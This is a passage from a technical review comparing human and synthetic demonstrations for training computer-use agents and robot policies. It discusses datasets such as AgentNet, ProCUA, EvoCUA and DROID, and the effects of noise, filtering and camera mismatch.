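Prolific supplied almost half of the annotators but only 5% of the recordings. Most recordings came from people who made dozens each, although practice in recording does not guarantee that someone knows the software. Wang and colleagues do not report error rates by source.

ProCUA probably contains many errors too. The pipeline relies on the model's own judgment of whether it succeeded, and Jung and colleagues describe discarding only examples with missing screenshots. In their sample, 64% of trajectories returned to an earlier screen at least once. This can be a sign of backtracking or retrying, but returning is sometimes necessary, so the figure is not an error rate.

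Neither team trained agents on AgentNet with and without its faulty steps, which would have isolated the effect of the noise. To compare human demonstrations with those from models, researchers could have Kimi-K2.5 carry out AgentNet's tasks and train UI-TARS on an equal number of recordings from each source. The PC Agent-E study (He et al.) came close to this comparison, but it used ten times as many attempts by Claude as human recordings.

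### Other differences between the datasets

Later in their report, Jung and colleagues list different reasons for ProCUA's advantage and leave out noise. They cite longer trajectories, a closer match to OSWorld's applications, and more keyboard use. Nearly half of ProCUA's labeled trajectories use LibreOffice, an office suite that also features heavily in OSWorld.

Demonstrators' skill may matter most in how they use the keyboard. Clicks make up about 63% of the actions in AgentNet and 41% in ProCUA. A click can miss, but a keyboard shortcut works wherever the button is. Someone who uses the menu because they don't know the shortcut has made no mistake, so a filter that removes errors would keep the recording, and the agent would learn a less reliable way to do the task.

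ProCUA also had an advantage over AgentNet because some of its tasks begin from example desktops supplied with OSWorld, including their files and open applications. The goals are new, but training on these desktops may expose an agent to some of the test's files. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2026), who also trained an agent on synthetic tasks in *EvoCUA*, removed tasks in certain categories if their starting setup matched one in the benchmark. Jung and colleagues do not describe a similar step.

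A mismatch in format could also have caused much of the fall. ProCUA's examples have exactly the layout the agent sees during tests, but Jung and colleagues do not explain how they formatted AgentNet or whether they included the written reasoning. Wang and colleagues' own agent also did badly without that reasoning.

In EvoCUA, Xue and colleagues trained two models on the same general data, which contained no extended reasoning. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, which normally reasons at length before it answers, fell from 78.1% to 68.1% on MMMU, a test of general knowledge and image understanding, and its answers became shorter. OpenCUA-72B, which had already been trained on data of this kind, lost only 1.5 points. Xue and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to a mismatch between the data and the model, which could happen even if the data contained no wrong answers.

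### When correct robot demonstrations lower success

In *What Matters in Learning from Large-Scale Datasets for Robot Manipulation*, Saxena, Bronars and colleagues (2025) studied how to combine a small set of demonstrations of one task with a large, varied collection. In simulation, they could vary the camera position, the layout or the type of movement while keeping the rest the same. Software generated the demonstrations by adapting about 500 human ones to new scenes, so the study did not examine differences in demonstrator skill.

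Additional demonstrations sometimes lowered the success rate. A robot trained on ten demonstrations of putting a carrot in a bin succeeded 50% of the time. Adding demonstrations with the same object or skill raised this to 70%, and adding only those with a similar camera position raised it to 97%. Adding demonstrations without the relevant object or skill lowered it to 30%.

Variety could also make up for a poor match. In another task, putting a bowl in a drawer, the robot succeeded 43% of the time when the additional demonstrations all came from the wrong camera positions and 90% of the time when they came from many positions. Differences in the color and pattern of objects hardly mattered.

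The researchers then tested the idea on a real robot with DROID, a large public dataset from several robotics labs. For each of six tasks, they recorded 20 or 50 demonstrations of their own and added either all of DROID or a selected part. Each policy made 20 attempts:

| Task | Own demonstrations only | With all of DROID | With the same object or skill | With a similar camera position as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
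| Serve a snack | 5% | 0% | 65% | 70% |
| Put a can in a bin | 60% | 0% | 15% | 85% |
| Pour | 50% | 0% | 35% | 75% |
| Wipe a board | 55% | 0% | 45% | 55% |
| Baking | 40% | 0% | 40% | 55% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 30% | 0% | 20% | 35% |

Adding all of DROID made the robot's movements erratic, and it failed every time. Choosing demonstrations by object or skill alone gave an average success rate of 37%, slightly below the 40% for the researchers' own demonstrations. Also selecting for similar camera positions raised the average to 63%. A robot that sees a cup from the left has to learn a different relationship between image and movement than one that sees it from the right, even if both operators do everything correctly.

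Saxena and colleagues suggest that too much variety destabilizes training. DROID's size may also have contributed, because 20 demonstrations have little influence on a loss computed over both datasets unless they receive extra weight. A larger model or longer training might have improved the result. The result is therefore a reason not to add a large dataset indiscriminately, but it doesn't imply that DROID's operators were careless.

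Training an Ubuntu agent on Windows recordings may be like training a robot on demonstrations filmed from a different camera position. Wang and colleagues found that agents trained on Ubuntu recordings scored higher on OSWorld, while those trained on Windows and macOS recordings scored higher on a Windows benchmark. But adding recordings from the other systems still helped, perhaps because Ubuntu recordings remained a large share of the data.

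### When human demonstrations beat synthetic ones

Although ProCUA succeeded with synthetic demonstrations, human ones worked better in *SynthDemo-RL* (2026), which compared the two sources for robots under much more equal conditions. The researchers generated synthetic demonstrations with guidance from a language model and kept only the successful ones. They matched the policy, the amount of training, the number of demonstrations and the source of the starting positions. Across three groups of tasks, policies trained on human demonstrations succeeded in an average of 97.7% of attempts, compared with 56.7% for those trained on synthetic ones.

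In the one group of tasks where the researchers compared variety, the synthetic demonstrations appear to have been at least as varied as the human ones. But the robot moved differently in the synthetic demonstrations, and the pretrained model predicted its actions less accurately. When the researchers limited the speed and rotation of the synthetic movements to human levels, the model predicted both kinds equally well. Demonstrations may therefore be easier to learn from if they resemble what a model already does.

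The same measurement would help explain the AgentNet result. Before training, researchers could check how well UI-TARS predicts the actions in AgentNet and in ProCUA. If AgentNet's actions were much harder to predict, even in recordings that reviewers had confirmed as correct, unfamiliarity would be a more likely cause of the fall than errors in the recordings.

### Filtering a robot's own attempts

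An older robot project shows how much data a strict filter can remove. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022) introduced SayCan, a Google system in which a language model chooses among a robot's learned skills. Over 11 months, operators recorded 68,000 demonstrations on ten robots. The robots also made 276,000 attempts on their own, and the researchers added the 12,000 successful ones, about 4%, to the training data.

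Besides failed episodes, raters excluded those in which the robot hit something, disturbed objects unrelated to the task, or was given an instruction that was impossible or already fulfilled. The last rule removes a form of intent mismatch, since an episode can't usefully demonstrate closing a drawer that is already closed.

Kulkarni and colleagues cite the 4% as an example of how much data crude filters can waste. But the discarded attempts were the robot's own, so the figure is weak evidence about the quality of human demonstrations. It also doesn't show whether a less strict filter would have produced a better policy.

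### Training on an agent's own experience

Developers of the leading commercial agents publish little about their training data. Several of the projects that publish more now use human recordings mainly as a starting point, or not at all. EvoCUA completed 56.7% of OSWorld-Verified tasks in January 2026, the best result for an openly available model at the time. Its training began with only about 1,000 demonstrations, which Xue and colleagues produced with the help of existing models. It then learned from its own attempts at synthetic tasks, each with a program to check the result.

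Xue and colleagues report that even successful attempts contain many redundant steps, and that agents trained on them without further cleaning may click the same spot endlessly. They therefore had a model identify the redundant steps and excluded them from training. For impossible tasks, they kept only the final action, in which the agent reports that the task can't be done.

The researchers also used failed attempts, comparing each one with a successful attempt to find the first step where the agent went wrong. They then trained the agent to prefer the better action at that step, and to stop and reconsider on the screen that followed the error. Like DAgger, this teaches the agent about situations it reaches itself, but the corrections come from a model instead of a person.

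The largest single gain in EvoCUA's development came from expanding the list of permitted actions, for example to let the agent hold down Shift while clicking. This added 4.8 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the initial demonstrations and 3.1 for the first round of training on successful attempts. Without such an action, an agent can't reproduce some correct demonstrations, however clean they are.

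The method also improved OpenCUA-72B, which had already learned from human recordings, by about 10.7 points in total, so human demonstrations and an agent's own practice can complement each other. Returns diminished with more data in a separate experiment that used only successful attempts, where 226,000 training examples improved OpenCUA-72B by 6.8 points and a million improved it by 8.1. Xue and colleagues believe that noise harms better models more, which would make cleaning the data more important as agents improve, but they did not test this separately.

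Another project, *AutoGUIWorld* (Hunyuan AI Data Team, 2026), creates training examples without using real software. A model plans a task, and an image generator draws the screen that should follow each action. These images can show buttons or menus that the real program doesn't have, so the team filtered out defective steps. Training on the remaining 79,266 examples raised a model's average score on OSWorld from 33.0% to 40.8%, so examples can evidently be useful even if nobody has carried out the actions in them.

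### Paid annotators and recorded employees

A project's collection rules affect how annotators perform tasks. Wang and colleagues asked for tasks of more than 15 steps and rejected those with fewer than five. These rules encourage complex tasks, but they also give annotators a reason to avoid shortcuts. Annotators could take ideas for new tasks from YouTube tutorials, so some were probably using a feature for the first time while recording it. They completed about ten tasks per hour, which left little time for practice.

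Employees recorded during their normal work, as at Meta, don't have to reach a minimum number of steps and generally know their software, but they don't write down their goals. Their recordings would probably contain fewer skill errors and more intent mismatch. The experiments with AgentNet and ProCUA don't test this trade-off, because every recording in those datasets has a stated goal.

The closest evidence comes from *VideoAgentTrek* (2025), which used unlabeled videos of people operating computers. An agent trained only on labeled examples completed 9.3% of OSWorld-Verified tasks. An agent trained on the videos first completed 15.8%, although part of that gain came from allowing it more computation during the test. Recordings without stated goals can therefore be useful as preparation for training on labeled examples. But people who make tutorial videos, unlike employees at work, have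 reason to choose a clear task and avoid interruptions.
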